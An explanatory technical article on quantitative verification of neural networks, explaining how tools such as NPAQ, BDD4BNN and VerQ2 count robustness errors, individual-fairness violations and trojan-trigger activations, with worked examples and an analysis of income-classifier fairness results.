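# Counting how often a neural network is unfair or obeys a trojan trigger

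## What it means to count a network's violations

Quantitative verification of neural networks is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so anyone who wants to rely on the network has to work it out afterwards. Ordinary verification establishes whether any input makes the network break a stated requirement, while quantitative verification establishes how many inputs do, or what share of them, with a guarantee on the answer. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents a version with provable error bounds and tests it on three problems: image classifiers that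 err after tiny changes to the picture, unfair decisions about people, and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network.

### Whether a violation exists, and how many there are

Most verification tools still check only whether a violation exists. In the field's annual competition, each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Under the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns ten points for proving that the condition always holds or for producing a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that finds one counterexample earns the same ten points whether the network has one or several billion.

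A proof that no violation exists makes a count unnecessary. A counterexample is much less informative, because a trained network nearly always has one somewhere. Training fits the network to a finite set of examples and only loosely constrains its behaviour on other inputs, which make up nearly all of the possible ones. Baluta and colleagues argued in 2019 that a few bad inputs are to be expected because training is partly random, and that designers usually claim that a network behaves well with high probability, rather than always. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) gives an example from fairness testing. It presents PyFair, a tool that searches for pairs of people who differ only in an attribute such as gender but get different decisions. PyFair readily found such pairs on existing benchmarks, but had more trouble proving that a network had none as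 networks grew.

A yes-or-no answer also cannot rank networks that all fail. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) considered the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and one safety requirement for when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate the requirement. For five of these, the researchers computed intervals for the share of violating inputs, each with at least 99% confidence. The intervals run from 0.45–5.01% for one network to 2.35–5.22% for another. All five overlap, so they do not settle which network is safest, though they rule out shares much above 5%. The benefit of counting is clearer in the paper's small test networks, where an exact count was feasible. Three that fail the same requirement do so on 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% of their inputs.

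For some uses, it matters only whether a violation exists, since an attacker who can choose the input needs only one that works. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) answer this objection in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* by comparing two image classifiers. The nearest misclassified picture is farther from the original in the first classifier than in the second, but beyond that distance errors fill most of the first classifier's neighbourhood, while the second has few errors. Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many randomly disturbed copies of the picture, gives the right answer with the second classifier and the wrong one with the first. Choosing the network by its distance to the nearest error would therefore have been a mistake for someone using this defence. The nearest error still matters to someone who faces an attacker without such a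 defence.

### Property, input space and share

A *property* is a yes-or-no condition on a network's inputs and outputs, written precisely enough for a machine to check. For example, "the output stays the same when only the gender field changes" is a property, but "the network is fair to women" is too vague to be one.

The *input space* is the set of all inputs that the count covers. If a network takes n inputs that are each 0 or 1, the space has 2ⁿ members, including combinations that never occur in practice. For a network that takes personal records, the space can include a teenager with a doctorate and forty years of work experience. For an image network, most of the space is visual noise. When inputs are continuous, researchers either count points on a fine grid or measure volume.

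The *count* is the number of inputs in the space that have the property, and the *share* is the count divided by the size of the space. Some studies count the inputs that satisfy a requirement, and others count the inputs that violate it. The two counts add up to the size of the space.

If C of the N possible inputs have the property, their share, C/N, is also the probability of drawing one of them when every input is equally likely. A plain count therefore treats the teenager with the doctorate as being as likely as a 40-year-old clerk. A probability that describes real use requires an *input distribution*, which gives every input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability is then the total weight of the inputs that have the property. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) define the problem as deciding whether a network meets its specification with at least a stated probability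 under a given distribution. The answer applies only to that distribution.

### Fairness and trojans as properties

*Individual fairness* here means that the decision stays the same when only a *protected attribute* changes. A protected attribute is an input feature, such as gender or race, that should not affect the outcome. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) distinguishes fairness for a single person from fairness for the whole input space, which requires the condition to hold for everybody the network could conceivably be shown. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) similarly separates local fairness, around given inputs, from global fairness. Only the global version gives a count over the entire space. Each violation is then naturally a pair of inputs, identical except for the protected attribute, that get different decisions. This definition is narrow because it compares a person only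 with someone who matches them in every other feature. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) also verifies a stricter condition, under which two people must get the same decision even if they differ in the protected attribute and, say, by up to five years in age.

*Demographic parity* holds when two groups receive the favourable decision at equal, or nearly equal, rates. Biswas and Rajan describe such group measures as average-case and individual fairness as worst-case. They warn that a group measure can miss discrimination that runs equally in both directions.

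A *trojan*, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network. A particular pattern in the input, called the *trigger*, sets it off. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph. The *target label* is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The usual measure of how well the trojan works is the *attack success rate*, which is the share of a stated set of inputs, usually test images, that receives the target label after the trigger is stamped on each one. Quantitative verification replaces the test set with every possible input that carries the trigger.

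### An example with eight inputs

A network with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, is small enough that we can count its violations by hand. Let the network f output 1 when x₃ = 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. An attacker changes the weights to get f₂, which outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₃ are both 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | f | f₂ | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
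| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The two networks differ in a single row. Baluta and colleagues used them in 2019 to illustrate a trojan with trigger x₃ = 1 and target label 0. Four of the eight inputs carry the trigger. The original network f gives the target label to one of these four, (0, 0, 1). The tampered network f₂ also gives it to (0, 1, 1), so the share of triggered inputs that get the target label rises from 25% to 50%. An existence check tests only whether there is at least one such input, so it returns "yes" for both networks and misses the attack.

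The figure for f is 25% even though nobody has tampered with f, because it normally outputs 0 on that input. A count of trigger-bearing inputs that receive the target label therefore measures a trojan only when compared with a baseline, such as the same network's count before the attack. The original illustration also includes a network in which the attacker changed several weights without changing any outputs. Its count stays at one because the count depends only on the network's outputs.

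The attack success rate on a test set can be quite different from the counted share, and both can be correct, because they are measured over different sets of inputs. For example, f₂ gives the target label to a triggered input exactly when x₁ = 0. If nine of ten test inputs have x₁ = 0, the attack success rate is 90%, while the counted share is 50%.

The same table can be read as a fairness problem, with x₁ as the protected attribute and 1 as the favourable decision. The eight inputs form four pairs, one for each setting of x₂ and x₃. Under f, the decision changes in one pair, where x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. Under f₂, it changes in both pairs with x₃ = 1. The answer to whether a violation exists is again "yes" for both f and f₂.

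Weights can change these numbers a lot. Suppose that x₂ = 1 for nine people in ten and, independently, x₃ = 1 for half of them. The one unfair pair under f then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, while the two under f₂ have a combined weight of 50%. This makes f₂ ten times as unfair as f, up from twice as unfair with equal weights.

Demographic parity compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Under f, people with x₁ = 0 get it on one input of four and people with x₁ = 1 on two of four, a gap of 25 percentage points. Under f₂, the rates are zero and two of four. In both networks the gap equals the share of unfair pairs, because every unfair pair favours the same group. The two measures can differ when unfair pairs favour different groups. For example, a third network outputs 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Changing x₁ flips the decision in all four pairs, but each group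 gets the favourable decision on two inputs of four, so demographic parity holds even though every pair is unfair.

### How far off the number may be

Exact counting is usually infeasible for realistic networks, so the methods return an estimate or a bound. An estimate is useful only with a statement of how wrong it may be, which can take two forms.

A *multiplicative* error bounds the ratio between the estimate and the truth. If the true count is C and the tolerance is ε, the estimate r has to satisfy

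C / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) × C.

The algorithms make random choices, so their accuracy is guaranteed only with some probability. An *(ε, δ) guarantee* means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported count is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar (2014), in *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs*, note that the chance of failure is easy to reduce by running the algorithm several times and taking the median. This chance depends on the algorithm's random choices and is unrelated to how likely the network is to meet a bad input.

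With an *additive* error, the reported share instead lies within a fixed distance η of the true share, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The difference between multiplicative and additive guarantees matters most when violations are rare. Suppose a network has 40 yes-or-no inputs, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a million of those combinations violate a property, or roughly one in 1.1 million. With ε = 0.5, a multiplicative guarantee puts the estimate between about 667,000 and 1.5 million. An additive guarantee with η = 0.001 allows anything from zero to about 1.1 billion, which is too wide a range to distinguish a million violations from none. If half the combinations violate the property, the additive guarantee is tighter. It keeps the estimate between 49.9% and 50.1% of all combinations, while the multiplicative guarantee allows anything between 33% and 75%.

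Under the multiplicative formula, r must be zero when C is zero, so computing r with an (ε, δ) guarantee also determines whether any violations exist. The formula also makes it important to choose whether to count fair or unfair pairs. If 99.9% of pairs are fair, estimating the number of fair pairs to within a factor of 1.5 reveals almost nothing about the number of unfair ones. Estimating that number with any precision requires counting the unfair pairs directly.

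Sometimes a user only needs to know whether the share stays below a limit θ. Baluta and colleagues defined an additive guarantee for that case in 2020. Their procedure returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the true share is at most θ, and "no" with the same probability if it exceeds θ + η. The procedure has no guarantee if the share is between those two values.

### Three ways to get the number

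**Counting the solutions of a formula.** One can write the network and the property together as a single logical formula whose solutions are exactly the inputs of interest. In the example, "x₃ = 1 and f outputs 0" simplifies to "x₃ and not x₁ and not x₂", which has one solution. For f₂ the formula is "x₃ and not x₁", which has two solutions because x₂ can be 0 or 1. Logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model", so the task is called *model counting*, and "model" here does not mean a neural network. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives a two-variable formula that is true when p and q agree. A satisfiability check returns "yes" for this formula, and a model counter returns 2. The approach suits *binarized neural networks*, whose weights and neuron outputs each take one of two values. Exact counting is intractable in general, but NPAQ, a tool Baluta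 and colleagues built in 2019, uses an approximate counter that gives an (ε, δ) guarantee.

**Proving regions one by one.** This method tries to settle a whole block of the input space with one proof, and splits the block if the proof fails. In the fairness example, f always outputs 0 on the block x₃ = 0, so one short proof covers two of the four pairs. f always outputs 1 on the block x₂ = x₃ = 1, which covers a third pair. The remaining pair is the violation. After the first proof alone, the procedure would report a *certified fraction* of 50%, the share of the space for which it has proved the property. This is a lower bound on the true 75%, and it holds with certainty. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy hiring network and 30 pairs of applicants. One proof covers 12 pairs and another covers 6, so after two splits the network is certainly fair for at least 60% of the pairs.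 The remaining pairs are undecided and may still be fair.

Splitting can also yield an exact count if it continues until every block is wholly good or bad. Marzari and colleagues did this in 2023 for a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, on a grid with steps of 0.01. They counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. The number of blocks can grow very fast with network size, and their exact counter did not finish within 24 hours on test networks with only five inputs.

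Sampling is the simplest method: draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and report the fraction that has the property. It requires no access to the weights, works on networks of any size, and allows any input distribution that can be sampled. The usual guarantee is additive, meaning that the absolute error is below a chosen bound with high probability. Sampling works poorly for rare events, because if the true share is p, it takes on the order of 1/p draws to have a fair chance of seeing one case. Chistikov and colleagues therefore regard sampling and formula-based counting as complementary, with sampling the better choice when the share is not close to zero.

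Some methods mix these approaches. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to propose blocks of the input space and keeps a block only if enough randomly drawn points inside it all have the property. The guarantee is then statistical, meaning that with high confidence at most a small part of each block lacks the property. In exchange, the user learns where the inputs with the property lie as well as how much of the space they fill. If those inputs are unsafe, a system can use the blocks to avoid them.

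## Turning a binarized network into a formula and counting its solutions

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ in 2019 to estimate how many inputs to a binarized network have a given property. It rewrites every neuron as a constraint on yes-or-no variables, translates the constraints into a format that standard logic software accepts, and runs an approximate counter on the result. Most of the 2019 tests concerned robustness, meaning how many slightly altered pictures a classifier gets wrong.

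### From a neuron to a threshold

A neuron in a binarized network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It then adds a constant, called the bias, and rescales the total with several more constants from training, a step called batch normalization. The neuron outputs +1 if the final number is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The constants can be any real numbers, but they only set the point at which the neuron's output switches.

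Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, all with weight +1, and a bias of −2. Batch normalization subtracts −0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2. The neuron therefore outputs +1 when

0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which rearranges to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. The inputs here are −1 or +1. To switch to 0 and 1, we replace each x by 2x − 1, which gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 3 ≥ −0.87, or x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.065. The left side is now a whole number, so the condition is the same as

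x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.

The neuron is simply a majority vote. For an input with weight −1, the constraint contains 1 − x in place of x.

This neuron is one of five hidden neurons in the network f from the eight-row table above. The output neuron gives 1 only if all five do. The majority neuron accepts (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and another neuron rejects (1, 1, 0), which leaves the three inputs on which f outputs 1. To turn f into f₂, the attacker sets the weight of x₂ in the majority neuron to zero, so that its constraint becomes x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. (A real binarized network has no zero weights, but allowing one keeps the example small.)

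The property being checked adds its own constraints. A trojan query fixes the inputs that form the trigger and requires the target label as output. A fairness query uses two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the protected attribute. A robustness query limits how many pixels may differ from a given picture, which is another threshold constraint.

### Helper variables and the count

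NPAQ's counter relies on a SAT solver, a program that finds a solution to a logical formula or proves that none exists. SAT solvers usually take a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several variables, or their negations, to be true. Without extra variables, expressing "at least 50 of these 100 inputs are 1" would take about 10²⁹ clauses. NPAQ instead encodes a circuit that sorts the inputs with the 1s first, and requires the 50th sorted value to be 1. The circuit needs a helper variable for each intermediate value, but the formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The largest formulas in the 2019 experiments had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, and NPAQ produced each in about a minute or less.

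Helper variables can distort the count. For x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, the sorting circuit is a single gate with two outputs, y₁ for the larger input and y₂ for the smaller, and the constraint is y₂ = 1. Only x₁ = x₃ = 1 satisfies it, but the compact encoding leaves y₁ free, so the formula has two solutions, one with y₁ = 0 and one with y₁ = 1. Twenty free variables would multiply the count by about a million. Dividing by a fixed factor afterwards does not correct this, because the number of free variables may differ from one input to the next.

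An existence check does not have this problem. It needs only an *equisatisfiable* encoding, meaning one that has a solution exactly when the original formula has one. But a formula with one solution is equisatisfiable with a formula that has a million. Baluta and colleagues therefore require a stronger relation, which they call *equi-witnessability*. An encoding that adds helper variables to a formula has this relation to it if two conditions hold:

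- Every solution of the original formula becomes a solution of the encoding for at least one choice of the helper variables.
- Every solution of the encoding is a solution of the original formula once the helper variables are dropped.

Together, these conditions mean that the original count equals the number of distinct settings of the original variables among the encoding's solutions. Counting these settings while ignoring all other variables is called *projected* model counting. NPAQ projects onto the network's inputs. In the gate example, both solutions have x₁ = x₃ = 1, so the projected count is one, matching the original count.

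Baluta and colleagues also prove that the relation still holds when formulas are joined, as long as each has its own helper variables. NPAQ can therefore translate neurons one at a time. The variables for the outputs of hidden neurons don't change the count, because the inputs determine their values.

### Counting by random halving

A formula may have far too many solutions to list, so ApproxMC, the counter inside NPAQ, estimates the total. It cuts the set of solutions into small random cells, counts one cell, and scales up. It makes the cuts with *XOR constraints*. To build one, it picks each input variable with probability one half, then tosses a coin to decide whether the number of 1s among the chosen variables must be even or odd. Each constraint keeps half of the solutions on average, so about one in 2ᵐ remains after m constraints. The SAT solver finds the remaining solutions one by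 one, excluding each one it finds, until it proves that there are no more. If it finds n, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ.

The network f outputs 1 on (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so the correct count is three. Suppose the first XOR constraint requires an odd number of 1s among x₁ and x₂. Two of the three solutions meet it, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. If the coin flip had chosen even instead, one solution would have remained, and the estimate would have been 2 × 1 = 2. The average of the two estimates is correct. A constraint on x₃ alone works less well because all three solutions have x₃ = 1, so the estimate is either six or zero.

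Such accidents matter less in larger cells. In the earlier network with 40 yes-or-no inputs and a million violations, fourteen XOR constraints leave an average of 1,000,000 / 16,384, or about 61, violations in the cell. If the solver finds 58, the estimate is 58 × 16,384 = 950,272, which is 5% too low. Any two violations satisfy the constraints independently of each other, so the standard deviation of the number in the cell is at most √61, or about 8. With ε = 0.8, the estimate is acceptable if the cell holds between 34 and 109 violations. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, the chance of missing that range is at most about 8%. The full proof is more involved because ApproxMC chooses the number of constraints as it runs. ApproxMC also repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate.

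The translation preserves the count exactly, so ApproxMC's (ε, δ) guarantee also applies to NPAQ. A smaller ε requires larger cells, and a smaller δ requires more repetitions.

### Hardness, and the case against sampling

Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting for binarized networks is *#P-hard*. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where any proposed solution is easy to check, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. The proof turns any list of clauses into a network. One neuron per clause outputs 1 unless every part of the clause is false, and a final neuron outputs 1 only if all the clause neurons do. An efficient exact counter for such networks could therefore efficiently count the solutions of any formula, which complexity theorists have strong reasons to think is impossible.

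Counting is hard even without binarization. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks, a standard type whose neurons replace negative totals with zero. It proves that counting the points in a specified finite set at which such a network outputs zero is #P-complete, even for networks three neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. Graph neural networks take a whole graph as input, and *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (2026) analyses how hard it is to count the graphs that such a network classifies positively.

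Approximate counting is also hard, because an estimate within a multiplicative factor of the true count is enough to determine whether the formula has any solution. Baluta and colleagues point out that sampling could not efficiently give such estimates for every formula unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions has a fast randomized algorithm. ApproxMC is consistent with this result because it relies on a SAT solver, which can take exponential time in the worst case but is often much faster in practice. Baluta and colleagues also argue that sampling is impractical for rare events, which do occur in security, because it needs too many samples.

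Both objections concern multiplicative error. The number of random inputs needed for an additive guarantee does not depend on how rare the property is or how large the input space is. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any share to within one percentage point with 99% probability. The same research group built its 2020 method on sampling with an additive guarantee.

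Sampling is practical even for multiplicative error unless the property is very rare. NPAQ's default settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with at least 80% probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, sampling meets that standard if about 25 or more samples are expected to have the property.

| Share of inputs with the property | Random inputs needed |
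|---|---|
| 10% | about 250 |
| 0.15% | about 17,000 |
| 1 million in 2⁴⁰ | about 28 million |
| 1 in 2⁶⁶ | about 2 × 10²¹ |

Nearly all the shares Baluta and colleagues report are 0.15% or more. Sampling could have estimated each of these to the same standard with about 17,000 runs of a small network, whereas NPAQ often took hours. If the share isn't known in advance, sampling can continue until enough hits appear. Counting solutions of a formula is worth the extra time when the property may be far rarer than this, or when the aim is to prove that no input has it.

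### What NPAQ could handle in 2019

The 84 networks in the original experiments were tiny by current standards, with one to three internal layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Baluta and colleagues derived 1,056 formulas from them: 960 for robustness, 60 for trojans and 36 for fairness. NPAQ solved 1,025 of these (97.1%) within 24 hours each on a single processor core. Most of the failures came from the deepest type of network.

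The default tolerance is loose, but the estimates may often be more accurate than it requires. In a test on three fairness formulas, tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the running time about sixteenfold but changed the estimates by roughly 10% at most. Three formulas are too few to establish how large the errors usually are.

The size of the input space is a poor guide to how long it takes to count a formula's solutions. Of the 31 formulas that NPAQ failed to solve in time, 26 concerned robustness, even though these had by far the smallest input spaces. The trojan and fairness queries covered up to 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ inputs, respectively. The robustness queries covered at most about 75 million pictures, since they allowed changes to no more than five of 100 pixels. At a billion elementary operations per second, running even the largest network on every picture would have given an exact answer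 in little more than an hour, well within the time limit.

### Exact counts

A *binary decision diagram* can give an exact count without listing the solutions. It is a flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the majority neuron, the diagram tests x₁ and then x₂. If they agree, the output is their shared value. If they differ, both branches lead to the same test of x₃. One pass through the diagram counts two solutions with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and two more with x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₃ = 1, for a total of four.

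*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds such diagrams for whole binarized networks. The diagram for a single neuron with n inputs and threshold k has only about k × (n − k) nodes, but the combined diagram for many neurons can be enormous. When the count covered the entire input space, a network with 36 inputs took three hours and 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs did not finish in eight hours. That rules out the method for the fairness and trojan queries of 2019, which ranged over 66 features and 96 free pixels.

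The method does much better on small neighbourhoods of a given picture. For a network that takes 784-pixel pictures, BDD4BNN took about six seconds on average to count the misclassified pictures among the roughly 16 billion that differ from the given one in at most four pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also used these exact counts to test NPAQ's guarantee. They ran both tools on 120 robustness queries. BDD4BNN solved all of them, and NPAQ solved 115. Of NPAQ's estimates, 89 were within the promised factor of 1.8, 19 were too high, and 7 were too low. Zhang and colleagues note that this success rate of 77% is below the promised 80%. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, since 115 estimates with an 80% chance of success each would give 92 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about four.

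The larger concern is that the default guarantee allows one estimate in five to be wrong by any amount. For the 784-pixel network with up to two changed pixels, NPAQ's estimates averaged 12,083 misclassified pictures per neighbourhood, while the true average was 28,736.

Many networks on phones and medical implants are *quantized*, meaning they round their numbers to a few bits rather than one. Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, a counting tool for such networks, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. Each hidden neuron's result is cut off at zero, is cut off at the largest number the format can hold, or falls in between. VerQ2 follows all three branches, uses a solver to discard the impossible ones, and counts the inputs at the end of each path. It models the rounding exactly, which avoids the errors of treating the numbers as real numbers.

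Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests of VerQ2 on small networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements. Each test covered a neighbourhood of one patient's data. VerQ2 returned an exact count of misclassified inputs in 119 tests, usually in about a minute. They estimated that trying every input would have taken about a day. Of the 119 counts, 114 were zero. In the other 41 tests, VerQ2 gave only a minimum count, because it finds misclassified inputs one at a time and did not finish in the 30 minutes allowed.

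VerQ2 is therefore most useful for counting events that are too rare for sampling to measure precisely. In one example, it counted exactly 374 misclassified inputs out of 2,951,578,112, or about one in eight million. When Downing and colleagues gave their own version of the 2020 sampling method 30 minutes per test, it narrowed the share only to an interval about 0.2 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish 374 errors from none.

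A more general approach is to translate the trained system into a program and derive the formula from the program. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) does this with an existing tool for checking C programs. The approach works in principle for any kind of classifier, but the resulting formulas are large. In tests on recognizing properties of graphs, the counters could not handle neural networks with more than 16 input features. For handwritten digits, *QuantifyML* had to use a decision tree instead of a neural network.

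One of Usman and colleagues' results for the decision tree shows why a count may need checking. They considered all pictures that differ from a picture of a 4 by at most one brightness step per pixel. According to the counter, the tree labels 99.99% of these correctly, but in a random sample of 10,000 it labelled only 63.58% correctly. Chance could explain a gap of about one percentage point in a sample that size, so either one of the figures is wrong or the sample did not cover the pictures evenly. Usman and colleagues do not explain the difference.

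### Counts that come with a proof

An (ε, δ) guarantee is a theorem about an algorithm, so a bug in the implementation can invalidate it unnoticed. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore have the counter produce a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate records how many XOR constraints the counter added and which solutions it found in the remaining cell. The checking program confirms that these are solutions, then has the solver produce a proof that the cell contains no others, which a proof checker verifies step by step. Yang and colleagues also proved that the checking software is correct and verified that proof by computer.

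To make this practical, they gave the solver direct support for neurons, so it no longer needs sorting circuits. The solver tracks how many of each neuron's inputs are true and how many are still undecided. With the majority neuron, two true inputs make the output true, and two false inputs make it false. If the output must be true and one input is false, the other two must be true. The solver can infer this from the original constraint, without thousands of clauses and helper variables.

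Yang and colleagues tested the system on the 960 robustness queries from 2019, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds. At least one misclassified picture exists in 835 of these queries (87%), so an existence check would give the same answer for all 835. The new system produced a fully checked count for 827 queries (86%), compared with 41 (4%) for the best earlier system, which used clauses. On the queries where both systems produced a fully checked count, the new one was 218 times faster on average. That comparison covers at most 41 queries, so the speedup may not hold for the rest.

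Most of the improvement is in certification. Without certificates, ordinary ApproxMC already counted 770 of the 960 queries, and the version with direct support for neurons counted 868. Certification was difficult for the clause-based system because each recorded solution had to include the value of every helper variable, which made the files huge.

The work also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output has to be false, the solver rewrites the neuron's constraint by negating its inputs. The code did not update the lists of input values the solver watches for, so the solver sometimes made wrong inferences about a neuron. Yang and colleagues report that the bug was hard to find through ordinary testing and that they found it when they ran the benchmarks through the certification system.

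A certificate shows that the counter carried out its steps correctly, but the random XOR constraints can still produce an unrepresentative cell. With δ = 0.2, a certified count may fall outside the guaranteed range up to 20% of the time.

The benchmark contained none of the 96 trojan and fairness formulas from 2019. NPAQ had timed out on only five of those, so they may be no harder to count than the robustness queries. This work did not test whether their certificates would be as quick to produce and check.

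## Income classifiers counted over every possible person

For their 2019 fairness experiment, Baluta and colleagues used the Adult data set, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. It describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes, such as age, education, occupation and working hours, and the task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ requires yes-or-no inputs, so the researchers sorted the numerical attributes into groups and gave every group and category a binary code, which produced 66 binary features.

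They trained four binarized networks on these features. Architecture 1 has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, architecture 2 has layers of 50 and 20, architecture 3 has layers of 100 and 50, and architecture 4 has layers of 200, 100 and 100. The largest has 45,402 parameters, according to *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023). The concern was that an employer might use such a network to set salaries, so a higher predicted income counts as the favourable decision.

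### Three queries for each change

The experiment covered three changes: from married to divorced, from female to male, and from white to black. Each query compares two people who are identical except for one sensitive feature, which has the value s₁ for the first person and s₂ for the second. Let z stand for all their other features, and let f(s, z) be 1 if the network predicts an income above $50,000 and 0 otherwise. The three queries count the settings of z for which

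- the decision stays the same: f(s₂, z) = f(s₁, z)
- the prediction is higher after the change: f(s₂, z) > f(s₁, z)
- the prediction is lower after the change: f(s₂, z) < f(s₁, z).

Every pair meets exactly one of these conditions, so the true shares add up to 100%. NPAQ estimated each share separately, which took 36 formulas for four networks and three changes. The results, in percent of all pairs, were:

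| Change | Architecture | Same | Higher | Lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 1 | 89.22 | 0.00 | 10.78 | 100.00 |
| | 2 | 76.59 | 4.09 | 20.07 | 100.75 |
| | 3 | 72.50 | 4.37 | 21.93 | 98.80 |
| | 4 | 81.79 | 3.81 | 13.75 | 99.35 |
| Female to male | 1 | 89.17 | 9.13 | 2.07 | 100.37 |
| | 2 | 74.94 | 18.69 | 6.58 | 100.21 |
| | 3 | 80.04 | 9.34 | 12.11 | 101.49 |
| | 4 | 83.86 | 5.84 | 10.19 | 99.89 |
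| White to black | 1 | 84.87 | 5.57 | 9.16 | 99.60 |
| | 2 | 79.82 | 14.34 | 8.63 | 102.79 |
| | 3 | 78.23 | 6.24 | 18.58 | 103.05 |
| | 4 | 82.21 | 5.84 | 10.35 | 98.40 |

On average, the decision changes in about 19% of pairs. Baluta and colleagues conclude that most of the networks have a "fairness score" below 81%, but in their own figures only half do. For every change, architectures 2 and 3 score below 81% and architectures 1 and 4 score above it.

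### What the guarantee settles

NPAQ ran with its default tolerance of ε = 0.8, so the true share may be up to 1.8 times smaller or larger than the estimate. For an estimate of 81%, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The network could therefore be perfectly fair or change its decision for up to 55% of all pairs.

Counting the pairs whose decision changes, which are rarer, gives a much tighter range. An estimate that 19% of pairs change puts the true share between 10.6% and 34.2%, so between 65.8% and 89.4% of pairs get the same decision. NPAQ has no separate query for all changes, but the higher and lower estimates can be added together. If both are within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, so is their sum.

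The tolerance also limits what the estimates show about the direction of bias. For architecture 1, changing female to male raises the prediction in an estimated 9.13% of pairs and lowers it in 2.07%. The true shares therefore lie within 5.1–16.4% and 1.2–3.7%. These ranges don't overlap, so the network favours men. For architecture 4, the estimates are 5.84% and 10.19%, but their ranges of 3.2–10.5% and 5.7–18.3% overlap, so the direction is uncertain. Two ranges are separate only if one estimate is more than 3.24 (1.8²) times the other. Only five of the twelve comparisons meet this condition: the four for marital status and the one for gender in architecture 1.

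Even these five are uncertain, because each estimate is only guaranteed to be within tolerance with at least 80% probability. For both estimates in a comparison, the guarantee falls to 60%, or 64% if the runs are independent. A claim about marital status in all four networks relies on eight estimates, and the guarantee that all eight are within tolerance is only about 17% for independent runs. When Baluta and colleagues raised the confidence from 80% to 99% on three formulas, with ε = 0.1, two took almost five times as long and the third did not finish within 24 hours.

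### How large the errors probably were

The actual errors seem to have been much smaller than the guarantee allows. The reruns at ε = 0.1, all for the "higher" column of architecture 2, changed the counts by about 10% at most. They lowered the gender estimate from 18.69% to about 17.1%, the race estimate from 14.34% to about 13.6%, and the marital-status estimate from 4.09% to about 4.0%.

The gender rerun shows that Architecture 2 also favours men. With the tighter tolerance, changing female to male raises the prediction in at least 15.5% of pairs, while the original estimate implies that it lowers the prediction in at most 11.8%.

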